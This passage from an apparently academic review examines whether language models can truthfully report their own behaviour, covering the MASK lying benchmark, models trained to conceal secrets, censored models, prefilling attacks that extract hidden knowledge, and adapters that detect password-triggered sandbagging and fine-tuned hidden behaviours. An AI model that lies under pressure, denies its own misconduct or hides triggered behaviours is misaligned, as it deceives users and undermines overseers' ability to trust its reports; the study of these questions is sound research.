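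Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four evaluations, asking 100 times for each condition. The estimated rates did not correlate with behaviour (0.00, interval −0.09 to +0.10). They consider this null result informative because the experiment had enough data to detect a useful signal. It counts against the idea that models have good estimates and conceal them only when an answer would expose them. It is weaker evidence against a fixed habit of denial, because deniability helps only if a model denies things to avoid exposure. A model with a fixed habit could apply it to each item on the list and leave the sensitive one out of its count.

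Other forms of cover worked for individual models. On PropensityBench, Llama 4 Maverick's correlation was undefined because of constant zeros, but it reached about +0.47 when the question was asked in slang with a remark that models do this all the time. The result replicated, but the same wording produced denials or noise from other models. Randomised response, in which chance gives each respondent an innocent reason for an incriminating answer, recovered a correlation of +0.47 on sycophancy, again for only one model. The signal came from how often that model chose the answer that gave it cover, not from greater candour.

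Blandfort and Pawar accept that changing the incentives could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, but they point to two findings that narrow the possibilities. Models still predicted themselves poorly when shown the exact items, and no change of tone made them generally more accurate. The first finding does not rule out a readout fault that persists even when the model sees the items. The second covers only the changes of tone they tried, mostly on smaller models.

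When a model refuses to answer, the evaluator can see that an answer is missing, whereas a false 0% looks like any other prediction. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, refused a question about its record on PropensityBench with reasoning switched off but answered it with reasoning on.

### What a model says under pressure

Lies are easier to identify if one first establishes what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for facts about the world in *The MASK Benchmark*. They wrote more than 1,500 scenarios in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as improving a statistic in a press release. The model responded to a scenario in one conversation and answered neutral questions about the same fact in others. Ren and colleagues repeated the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. If the answers were inconsistent, they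 recorded the model as having no belief and did not count a lie.

A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief. A model can therefore lie and accidentally say something true, or honestly say something false. An automated judge extracts the belief and the statement from the model's replies, and its final verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases.

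In an early 2025 comparison of ten models, the share of scenarios in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (rank correlation +0.87) but also less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The evaluator can be even surer of what the model knows in cases from *The MASK Benchmark* where the prompt supplies the true facts and encourages a false account. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that these cases need no separate questions about belief, because the facts are already in the context. A false statement is then unlikely to come from ignorance, though the model might misread the prompt.

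This design is harder to apply to self-reports. The neutral questions work because a model has little reason to misstate a poverty statistic when nothing depends on it. But a model may deny its own misconduct even when asked in a neutral setting, so B might not reflect what it believes. The evaluator would then need a belief measure that doesn't rely on direct answers, such as a probe that has passed its controls.

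Blandfort and Pawar used MASK differently, asking models to predict how often they would lie. Models underestimated their lying by 0.34 when given only descriptions, but overestimated it by 0.15 when shown the exact statements and the pressure applied to them. Vivid detail could therefore overcome the denial. Even then, the models' predictions correlated only weakly with actual lying (+0.20), so they were more willing to admit lying but still knew little about when they would lie.

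### Knowledge a model was trained to withhold

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing it. Another gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and the third followed encoded instructions but would not reveal them. The models did well on tasks that required the secret information, so any denial of having it was false.

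The researchers then gave a smaller model one attempt to discover each secret, or five for the coded instructions, using various techniques. The most effective was prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These techniques revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for the gender and coded-instruction models. They worked less well for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, but improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language. Training a model to deny something can thus leave the information easy to extract in contexts unfamiliar to the model.

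Reading the activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the information appears in the activations in only some runs. A null result from the logit lens or a similar tool may therefore mean only that the question did not activate the knowledge, not that the model lacks it.

Such a run has no internal estimate that could be lost in the readout, so prefilling may cause the model to retrieve the information rather than expose something already present when it refused. Determining which happened would require examining the original run before the denial.

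Models trained to keep secrets may differ from models that withhold things for ordinary reasons. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese models trained by their developers to censor politically sensitive subjects. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answered correctly. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. The researchers took the facts from an uncensored model's answers and checked them with another model.

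The most effective techniques included removing the usual chat format, putting 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model to be honest about unrelated matters. In one successful prompt, the model continued a document that quoted a censored AI and then an "Unbiased AI", and it gave true information in the second voice. Giving false answers looks like a habit attached to the assistant's role, because changing the role weakened it. No technique eliminated false answers, so knowledge that a model demonstrably has can stay partly hidden.

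These results only partly apply to self-reports. A model is unlikely to name specific symbols of the Tiananmen protests correctly by chance, so even an occasional correct answer is good evidence of knowledge. But if a change of wording moves a self-reported rate from 0% to 40%, and the true rate happens to be 40%, the match could easily be luck. To count as evidence of self-knowledge, the new wording has to produce accurate rates across many situations, and the answers have to fit that model better than they fit other models.

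*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* draws a related distinction. Methods for eliciting withheld facts start from evidence that the model knows those facts, such as occasional correct answers. Methods for getting a model to describe its behaviour don't assume it knows how it behaves, so when they fail, the reason may be that it doesn't know.

### Admissions of misbehaviour

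A model may also admit afterward what it would have denied beforehand. After GPT-4o made statements under pressure, Ren and colleagues released it from its role and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly been honest or dishonest. Casademunt and colleagues likewise found that censored models could classify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could.

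These admissions show that a model can recognise a false statement it was still willing to make. They don't require self-knowledge, because the statement is in the transcript and anyone who knows the relevant fact can see that it is false. The appropriate comparison is an outside model with equal knowledge that is shown the same transcript. Admissions of past lies also don't show that the model could have predicted those lies.

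Researchers now train models to make such admissions. One of the datasets that Casademunt and colleagues used for honesty training contains conversations in which an assistant deceives a user and then confesses. They trained only on the honest replies, none of which concerned the censored subjects. Honesty training was among the most reliable ways to increase truthful answers about those subjects, which suggests that a model's willingness to tell the truth can extend beyond the training examples.

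Another method, Split Personality Training, adds an adapter with an "honest persona" that reviews what the model has just written and marks it pass or fail. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* cites a 96% detection rate for this method in a test with Llama-3.3-70B. As with the follow-up questions to GPT-4o, the reviewer can see the text it is judging.

Training a model to confess can also produce false confessions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested an adapter trained to make models disclose hidden behaviours. On models where it gave almost no correct reports, more than 95% of the time it confidently described behaviours they did not have. An evaluator who assumed every confession was honest would have thought the adapter had succeeded. To catch this error, the evaluator has to check whether the confession names the right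 behaviour and how often models with no hidden behaviour confess.

### When recovery or failure is informative

If a model answers accurately under a new incentive or wording, it can form an estimate under those conditions. Often the simplest explanation is that it already had the estimate and withheld it, but the new prompt may have supplied information or led the model to retrieve knowledge it had not used before. The case for withholding is strongest when the new prompt adds nothing relevant to the answer and a probe finds the same estimate in the original run. An evaluator who tries many wordings also has to test the best one on new data.

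If nothing recovers accurate answers, the strength of the evidence for ignorance depends on how well the techniques work on models that do have the knowledge. Suppose an evaluator initially considers ignorance and withholding equally likely. A technique recovers withheld estimates 60% of the time and never produces accurate answers from an ignorant model. If it fails, the probability of ignorance is

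0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71.

After three failures with independent techniques of this quality, the probability would be 0.94. But if all three fail for the same reason, for example because each leaves the model in its role as an assistant, the second and third failures add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.71.

Researchers would need evidence for the 60% in this example. Cywiński and colleagues found that showing their models many examples of other assistants revealing secrets largely failed to draw out secrets the models were known to have. If that technique finds nothing in another model, the result is therefore only weak evidence that the model is withholding nothing. To test techniques on self-reports, researchers could train models to behave at known rates in different situations, confirm that they can report those rates, and then train them to deny the behaviour. The share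 of rates that each technique recovers would show how much weight to give its failure on other models, provided that ordinary models withhold information in a similar way.

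## Whether the report and the behaviour share a cause

Although a wrong self-report shows that something failed between the behaviour and the report, a correct one may be right only by coincidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of its computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got its answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The description was wrong, but it would have been right if the model had used that method. The model would probably have given the same description in either case, because people explain addition that way.

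A self-report is grounded if the internal state that causes the behaviour also causes the report. Faithfulness measures only whether the report and the behaviour agree, and the information measures used earlier don't test for this causal link either. If training produces both a behaviour and a separate description of it, I(B;R) can be high even though the state that causes the behaviour has no effect on the description.

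Grounding matters most when an evaluator relies on self-reports in situations nobody has tested. If a model's behaviour changes, a grounded report should change with it, whereas a model that has only memorised a correct description of itself will keep giving that description.

### Right by a separate route

Researchers usually test for grounding by changing an internal state and checking whether the report changes with it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention can also reach the report without passing through the state. They call this causal bypassing and give three examples:

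- Fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it the fixed fact "I am risk-seeking". If it somehow stopped taking risks, it would still describe itself that way.
- A hint in the prompt may influence a model's reasoning and separately lead the model to mention the hint.
- Injecting the concept "bread" may make a model talk about bread whether or not it has noticed the injection.

Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions of its own replies shifted when further fine-tuning changed those replies. This may not mean that the predictions and the replies share a cause, because the new training examples may have changed each separately.

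The only general remedy Morris and Plunkett know of is to find an intervention that can't plausibly produce an accurate report except through the state itself. They thought concept injection met this standard when a model reports that an injection took place, because an injected concept such as "bread" has nothing to do with injections. They did not think it met the standard when the model names the concept.

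A reader of the post disagreed even about the first kind of report, arguing that a model might answer "yes" only because that lets it bring up the injected concept. Lindsey's control makes this less likely, because it let the model discuss any concept after answering "no". Another comment on the post proposes a harder test, in which the experimenter tells the model that any injected thought will be about some other concept. If the injected concept were bread, for example, a push to talk about bread would then favour answering "no".

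### What kind of link is enough

Researchers also disagree about which causal links should count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

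Comșa and Shanahan apply this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In one, a model wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed that its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. They reject this as an imitation of how human writers talk. In the other, the model wrote a sentence about elephants and used it to judge whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At a low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "high". They count these reports as introspection because the setting shaped the sentence, which in turn shaped the answer, even though the model has no direct access to the setting.

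*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* counters with a case in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. A causal process links the fever to the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. The paper therefore requires privileged access for introspection, meaning that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

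The paper's experiments repeat the temperature test with four OpenAI and Google models at settings from 0 to 2. The prompts ask for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. In a second experiment, models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither did better than chance.

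The models therefore seem to have judged temperature from style, which any reader can do. A model could also use information that readers don't have. It computes the probability of each word as it writes, and a high temperature makes it choose improbable words more often, so its activations could contain an estimate of the temperature even though its answers don't reflect one. The experiments used only the models' outputs, so they can't show whether the models lacked this estimate or had it but didn't use it when answering.

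The two definitions are useful for different purposes. When an evaluator is deciding whether to ask the model at all, it matters whether the model has privileged access, because otherwise an outside observer would do as well. To look for a fault, the evaluator needs to know which states affect the report and how. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* similarly ties the lightweight definition's plausibility to spelling out the details of the causal link.

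Singh and colleagues think that even privileged access is not enough. They write the condition in terms of information. If t is the text, h(t) the model's activations on that text and y(t) the correct report, then

I(t; y(t)) should be low and I(h(t); y(t)) should be high.

A fixed model processing ordinary text can't meet this condition if we read it literally, because the model's activations contain only information already in the text. The condition makes sense only if I(t; y(t)) stands for what an observer without the model's weights could work out from the text. Concept injection avoids the problem because the experimenter changes the activations independently of the text.

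Singh and colleagues argue that even a model that meets the condition may be doing only ordinary processing. A model that labels a film review as positive also computes the label from its activations, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the term for a second-order process, which takes another of the model's computations as its input. In people, the two levels can fail separately. For example, someone may answer a question correctly but badly misjudge how likely the answer is to be correct. They conclude that behaviour alone can't establish introspection, because their definition concerns the mechanism. Researchers would need to show, for example, that disrupting the process behind a report leaves the reported behaviour intact.

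If a preference drives a model's choices and a simple readout turns the same preference into words, the report is grounded even if no separate part of the model monitors the preference. Looking for a fault in self-report therefore doesn't require evidence of such monitoring. But behavioural evidence alone can't show that a report is grounded, because the same accurate answers can come from a shared cause or from two separate ones. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell which.

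### When steering moves the rating

*Don't Ask* uses steering to test whether models' ratings of their own states depend on those states. The experiments cover wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. To find the steering direction for wellbeing, for instance, the experimenters compared a model's activations when it was told to act happy with its activations when it was told to act sad. The direction therefore represents a manner of responding, which need not involve any feeling.

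Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After each reply, the experimenters asked the model to rate its current state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer before continuing. They used the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one:

rating = Σ d · P(d), for d from 0 to 9.

Steering changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The average rating differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points between steering down and steering up, depending on the state. Steering also changed the models' replies. In every combination, another model comparing the replies in pairs identified which way the steering was meant to push them more often than chance. So steering along the same direction can influence both the behaviour and the report.

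But this influence hardly showed in ordinary conversation. Where the rating had a clear positive association with the probe's score on the reply just before the question, that score explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating. The corresponding figure for the probe's score at the start of the answer was 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose.

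Asking the question changed what it was supposed to measure. The probe's score at the start of the model's answer differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply had an equally large effect. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between scores at the start of an ordinary reply and at the start of the answer to the rating question was only 0.12.

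The ratings also failed to distinguish the four states. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

These results suggest faults at both stages. By the time the model answers, its activations no longer reflect the earlier state well, so the internal estimate is poor. The readout then mixes information about several states. Steering alone would have revealed neither fault, because the experimenters kept it on while the model answered. Steering shows that a state can affect the report if it is strong enough when the model answers. Geiping's requirement is more useful. For a model to have a sense of its own internal state, natural changes in that state must change its report even when the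 visible text stays the same.

### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

If researchers want to know whether a model can report what drives its ordinary choices, they need a behaviour that the model can't describe from general knowledge. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created one by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats. The options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The correct choice was the option with the higher total

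U(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value on a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for ceiling height and −80 for floor area, and the other attributes are equal. A flat that scores 0.9 for height and 0.2 for area gets 54 − 16 = 38 points. One that scores 0.4 for height and 0.7 for area gets 24 − 56 = −32, so Macbeth takes the first. The models trained on 50 such choices for each character, 5,000 in all, and were never shown the weights.

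Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make new choices and used a logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers showed each model two options and asked only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The averages of ten such reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

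Common sense can't explain these correlations, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The untrained models' reports correlated with the trained models' learned weights at only 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o mini. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their choices, because they made none in the conversations where they gave their reports.

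The experiment doesn't rule out causal bypassing, though. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may, as a side effect, have trained the models to report the weights accurately without introspecting. The reports also may not be about the model. The model chose on Macbeth's behalf, so it may have learned Macbeth's tastes and used that knowledge both to choose and to answer. The report could then be grounded in the preference behind the choices without the model knowing anything about itself as such.

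### Choosing well before reporting well

Finding out whether the choices and reports share a cause requires access to the weights, which OpenAI doesn't publish, so Atkinson and colleagues repeated the training with open models. The unfaithful and faithful versions of Qwen3-32B described earlier are two checkpoints, or saved stages, of the same training run. In the table, decision performance is the correlation between the intended preferences and those the model's choices reveal.

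| Version of the adapter | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Before any of this training, the model's choices and reports agreed moderately well, and Atkinson and colleagues suspect that both followed common sense. The new preferences broke this agreement, and it began to return only in the largest of the five Qwen3 models they tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion weights.

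To locate the preferences, they removed the adapter one layer at a time, starting from either end, and measured how well the choices and reports still matched the intended preferences. The effects appeared five or six layers earlier at checkpoint 3000 than at checkpoint 1000. This fits their guess that reports can draw on preferences only if those preferences are in early enough layers.

They tested the guess by restricting which layers could be trained. With an adapter on all 40 layers, Qwen3-14B learned the choices but didn't report its preferences faithfully. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more faithful. Smaller adapters alone can't explain this, because faithfulness was around zero or negative when they froze the early layers and trained only the later ones.

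At checkpoint 1000, the preference drives the choices but seems to come too late in the network to shape the reports. This best fits the case, among the four distinguished earlier, where the information is inactive when the model is asked. The model may then fall back on a common-sense guess, so the generic-answer case could also apply. Comparing the reports at checkpoint 1000 with those of the untrained model would test whether it does.

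A faulty readout is also possible, and some results from the smaller models suggest one. The 4- and 8-billion-weight versions had clearly negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to be the reverse of their choices. Because the preferences were random, reports that contained no information about them should have produced correlations near zero. Consistently reversed reports must therefore contain some information, even if the readout reverses the sign. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain the negative scores, but they speculate that preferences in early layers lead to faithful reports and preferences in later layers to unfaithful ones.

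A probe on the asking run could help settle the matter. The researcher would train it to read some characters' weights from the activations at each layer, then test it on the other characters. The probe couldn't work out a new character's weights from the text, as most probes might, because the preferences are random and the prompt contains no clue to them. If it succeeded on new characters at checkpoint 1000, the information would have to come from what the model had learned, and the fault would be in the readout. If it failed, that would suggest the information was inactive, though the probe might also have missed it.

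The delay may not be typical. When Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, its faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training, although they tested only one run. Reasoning could help by letting the model work through a choice and activate the preference. It could also help if the preference arises too late in each forward pass, because anything the model writes becomes available to the early layers when it produces the next token. In Google's Gemma 4 models, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. A Gemma adapter that produced faithful reports again had its preferences in early layers.

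### Comparing the two computations

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't require checking the reports. If a preference drives both choices and reports, the same parts of the adapter should affect both.

For this they used the small further adapters they had built on the two checkpoints, each for one new character. The two adapters for a character had the same training data and starting weights, and differed only in the underlying checkpoint. The checkpoint already supplied general skills such as recognising the task, so the small adapter could mainly encode the character's preferences. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters made good choices but only the one on checkpoint 3000 led to faithful reports.

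They then used attribution patching, which gradually turns an adapter on and estimates how much each part contributes to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, and compared the resulting lists of scores:

attribution similarity = (a_choice · a_report) / (‖a_choice‖ ‖a_report‖).

This cosine similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). The difference was 0.21 in a check with ten randomly selected pairs and no requirements for accuracy or faithfulness.

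Attribution scores only estimate the effect of an intervention, so they also intervened directly. They ranked the small adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top k and tested the adapter on the other task. If f is the model's output distribution with the whole small adapter, f_k its distribution with k matrices and f₀ its distribution with none, then

share recovered = 1 − KL(f ‖ f_k) / KL(f ‖ f₀).

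Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover a given share. This is evidence against causal bypassing, because if training had created a separate description of the preferences elsewhere in the adapter, the matrices that matter most for choosing should have had little effect on the reports. The evidence isn't conclusive, since one matrix can hold both a preference and a separate description of it.

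Another weakness of the comparison between faithful and unfaithful models is that all the faithful ones used checkpoint 3000 and all the unfaithful ones used checkpoint 1000. Some other effect of longer training might therefore have increased the similarity. Atkinson and colleagues also compared 100 characters within checkpoint 1000, which avoids this problem. Characters with more similar attributions tended to have more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375).

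The method also distinguishes groups better than individual models. The similarity scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among faithful models and 0.10 among unfaithful ones. If both groups followed normal distributions, about 59% of faithful models would score above 0.28, compared with 2% of unfaithful ones, making faithful models about 26 times as likely to score above that level. Unfaithful models would be only 2.4 times as likely to score below it, because 41% of faithful models would too. Atkinson and colleagues regard low similarity as weak evidence against faithfulness. They add that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", giving the right answer without using the state it describes.

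So far, the method has worked only on preferences that researchers added. Each preference was a weighted sum of five attributes and sat in a small adapter that researchers could switch on and off. A tendency such as giving way to insistent users develops during ordinary training and is probably spread across the model's original weights. To apply the same test to it, researchers would first need a way to isolate the parts of the model that produce it.

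## What training on self-reports repairs

A small amount of training can help to locate a fault, because a few examples may correct how a model reports what it knows but cannot teach it many new facts. Suppose a researcher measures how often a model gives way to insistent users in 100 unrelated situations, then trains it to state the correct rates for 50 of them. If the model then states accurate rates for the other 50, it probably already had the information, and the training taught it to report it. If it improves only on the 50 it was trained on, it has probably memorised those rates.

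Success on new situations has other possible explanations. The rates may follow a pattern that anyone could learn from the examples, such as the model giving way more often on science questions. Training a second model on the same examples, as Binder and colleagues did for single replies, tests for this. The training may also have taught the model to work out an estimate that it never computed before. In that case, the weights already contained what the estimate required, but the model had no estimate to report when it was first asked, so its readout was not at fault.

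The content of the training examples also matters. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared training on explanations built around the model's own predictions with training on the correct answers to the same classification tasks. Training on explanations raised the faithfulness scores of models with 13 billion weights by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292 for three styles of explanation. Training on correct answers often raised the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them, so practice at the task does not explain the improvement.

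### A target that moves

A model uses the same weights to behave and to describe its behaviour, so training it to describe itself can change what it does. Suppose a model backs down 40% of the time when challenged, and a researcher trains it to answer "40%" when asked how often it does so. The training also happens to reduce the actual rate to 20%. If the researcher checks the model's answer against the old record, it will look perfectly accurate, even though it is now 20 points too high.

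The researcher could measure the behaviour again and train the original model on the new rate. Suppose that training on a rate p always produces a model that gives way at a rate of 10% + p/4:

| Rate the model learns to state | Rate at which it then gives way | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| 15% | 13.75% | 1.25 points |

The two rates approach a fixed point of 13.3%, the only rate at which this model's behaviour would match what it had learned to say. If a change of one percentage point in the stated rate moved the behaviour by more than one percentage point, further rounds would increase the error.

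Blandfort and Pawar carried out one round of such training on four models. They used yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. For some questions, a "yes" affirms the trait being tested, and for others a "no" does. They calculated an acquiescence gap for each category:

gap = rate of affirming when "yes" affirms − rate of affirming when "no" affirms.

A model that tends to say "yes" regardless of the question has a large gap. The gaps of different models barely correlate, so a generic answer about AI assistants should not predict them. In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to say how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured.

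The table gives results for 40 categories left out of training. The first three columns of figures show correlations between predicted and measured gaps. The last column shows the average change in the gap caused by training.

| Model | Before training, own behaviour | After training, own new behaviour | After training, old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
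| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model whose behaviour has shifted still partly describes its old behaviour, and they give Llama as the main example. The correlations support this for Qwen, whose predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, but Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better. Llama got the new ordering of the categories largely right, though its stated rates might still be at the old level, which a correlation would not detect. The researchers could find out whether the predictions described the old or the new behaviour only by measuring the behaviour again.

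Training can also make a model easier to predict by making its behaviour more typical. On DiscrimEval, a demographic bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted the retrained Gemma better, by 0.12. Blandfort and Pawar subtract the second figure from the first and count the remaining 0.29 as the gain in self-knowledge. The same calculation gives between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three models. Most of DeepSeek's 0.14 comes from the other models' average predicting its behaviour less well after training, since its self-reports improved by only 0.04. The gains did not carry over consistently to exam performance or sycophancy.

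### Single replies and general tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on 30,000 questions about single replies, following Binder and colleagues. The training worked well for self-reports about single replies, including replies to kinds of prompts it had not covered, but barely improved self-reports about general tendencies.

| Model | Always guessing the commonest answer | Accuracy on single replies, before and after | Correlation for tendencies, before and after |
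|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Training on rates, by contrast, improved some of the rates that models stated from a description, but did not consistently improve their predictions of their own behaviour on exact items.

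Blandfort and Pawar think that information about a single reply is already in the activations when the model reads the prompt, so training it to predict that reply only has to repair the readout by connecting it to this information. They suspect that no single run contains a general rate. If they are right, training the model to report rates can only add facts, by storing links between types of question and numbers. The gains on the 40 untrained categories don't fit this explanation of rates very well, because a stored number should help only with questions like those in the training set, though some of the 40 may have been similar enough.

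Some proposed tests need only the models' answers. One is to show the model all the items in a condition together, ask it to predict its overall rate, and compare the answer with the average of its predictions for each item. Both methods give the model the same information, so a worse result on the combined question would suggest that it has trouble averaging. In another test, the model writes out its reply to an item before turning it into a prediction. If this improves the prediction, the model can simulate itself but doesn't normally do so when asked to predict its behavior.

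### How many examples a model needs

If a model already has most of what it needs to report a state, it should learn to report it from few examples. An outside model would need more, because it also has to learn how the first model works. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to describe features of its own activations in words, and trained Qwen3-8B to describe the same Llama features. A third method copied the description of the most similar training example.

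With 0.8% of the training data, or 1,024 examples per layer, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final score on four measures. Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final score, and the copying method reached 55% to 75%. Llama also had the highest final scores, so its lead was greater than these percentages suggest.

This is evidence of privileged access in a practical sense, since Llama learned to interpret its own activations with less help than Qwen. However, the two models did not differ in their access to the information. Geiping points out that in two of the three tasks, the researchers gave the model the internal state as part of its input. Those tasks test whether a model can describe a state it is given, which Llama had to learn little to do. They don't test whether the model could have accessed that state when asked an ordinary question about itself.

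Qwen, the outside model, was also a weak comparison. It reached a smaller share of its final score than the copying method did on every measure, perhaps because Llama's activations were in a form unfamiliar to it. As in the dispute over Binder and colleagues' results, a model more similar to Llama would make a better comparison.

### One reporter for many models

Using a reporting adapter prevents training on self-reports from changing the behaviour being reported. The researcher measures the behaviour with the adapter off and switches the adapter on only to ask questions.

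In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues train one such adapter for use on many models. They make many versions of one base model, each with a small behaviour adapter that gives it a known habit. One group, for example, answers maths questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers freeze the behaviour adapters and train the shared reporting adapter to describe each version's habit. They then test it on held-out versions, have another model score the descriptions from 1 to 10, and use preferred and rejected descriptions for a second round of training. Some of the rejected descriptions are accurate accounts of other models' habits, which should make the adapter less likely to give a plausible description that doesn't fit the model in question.

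This applies the diagnostic idea to whole models. If the adapter correctly describes a habit that was not in its training data, the information must come from the model it is attached to.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released adapter on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviours. They asked each of 100 general questions about the model's behaviour five times, and counted a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour.

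| Hidden behaviour | What the model was fine-tuned on | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in French | French replies to prompts with a rare marker | 0.00 |
| Inserting French phrases | Mixed-language replies to prompts containing some French | 1.00 |
| Replying in the form of a computer terminal session | Such replies to prompts with a personal aside | 1.00 |
| Phrasing everything as a request for cooperation | Such replies to word-counting tasks | Near 0 |
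| Telling falsehoods | Wrong answers to trivia questions | 0.08 |
| Giving harmful advice | Fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient | 0.37 |
| Bringing up German nationalism | Names of former German cities in reply to numbers | 0.33 |

When the behaviour was replying in French or asking for cooperation, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behaviour. These are the false confessions mentioned earlier.

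The two perfect scores may also be less impressive than they look, because the adapter may have already learned to describe both behaviours during training. When Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed how the adapter's training data would be split by default, both behaviours fell in the training set. They could not confirm that the released adapter used this split.

Another result suggests that the adapter relies partly on recognising familiar traces in the weights. Kutsyk and Zieliński again taught a model to insert French phrases, using the same data but a larger behaviour adapter on fewer layers. The hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10, and restoring the missing layers did not help. The model had the same habit in both cases, so the absence of a habit cannot explain the drop.

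### One reporter for each model

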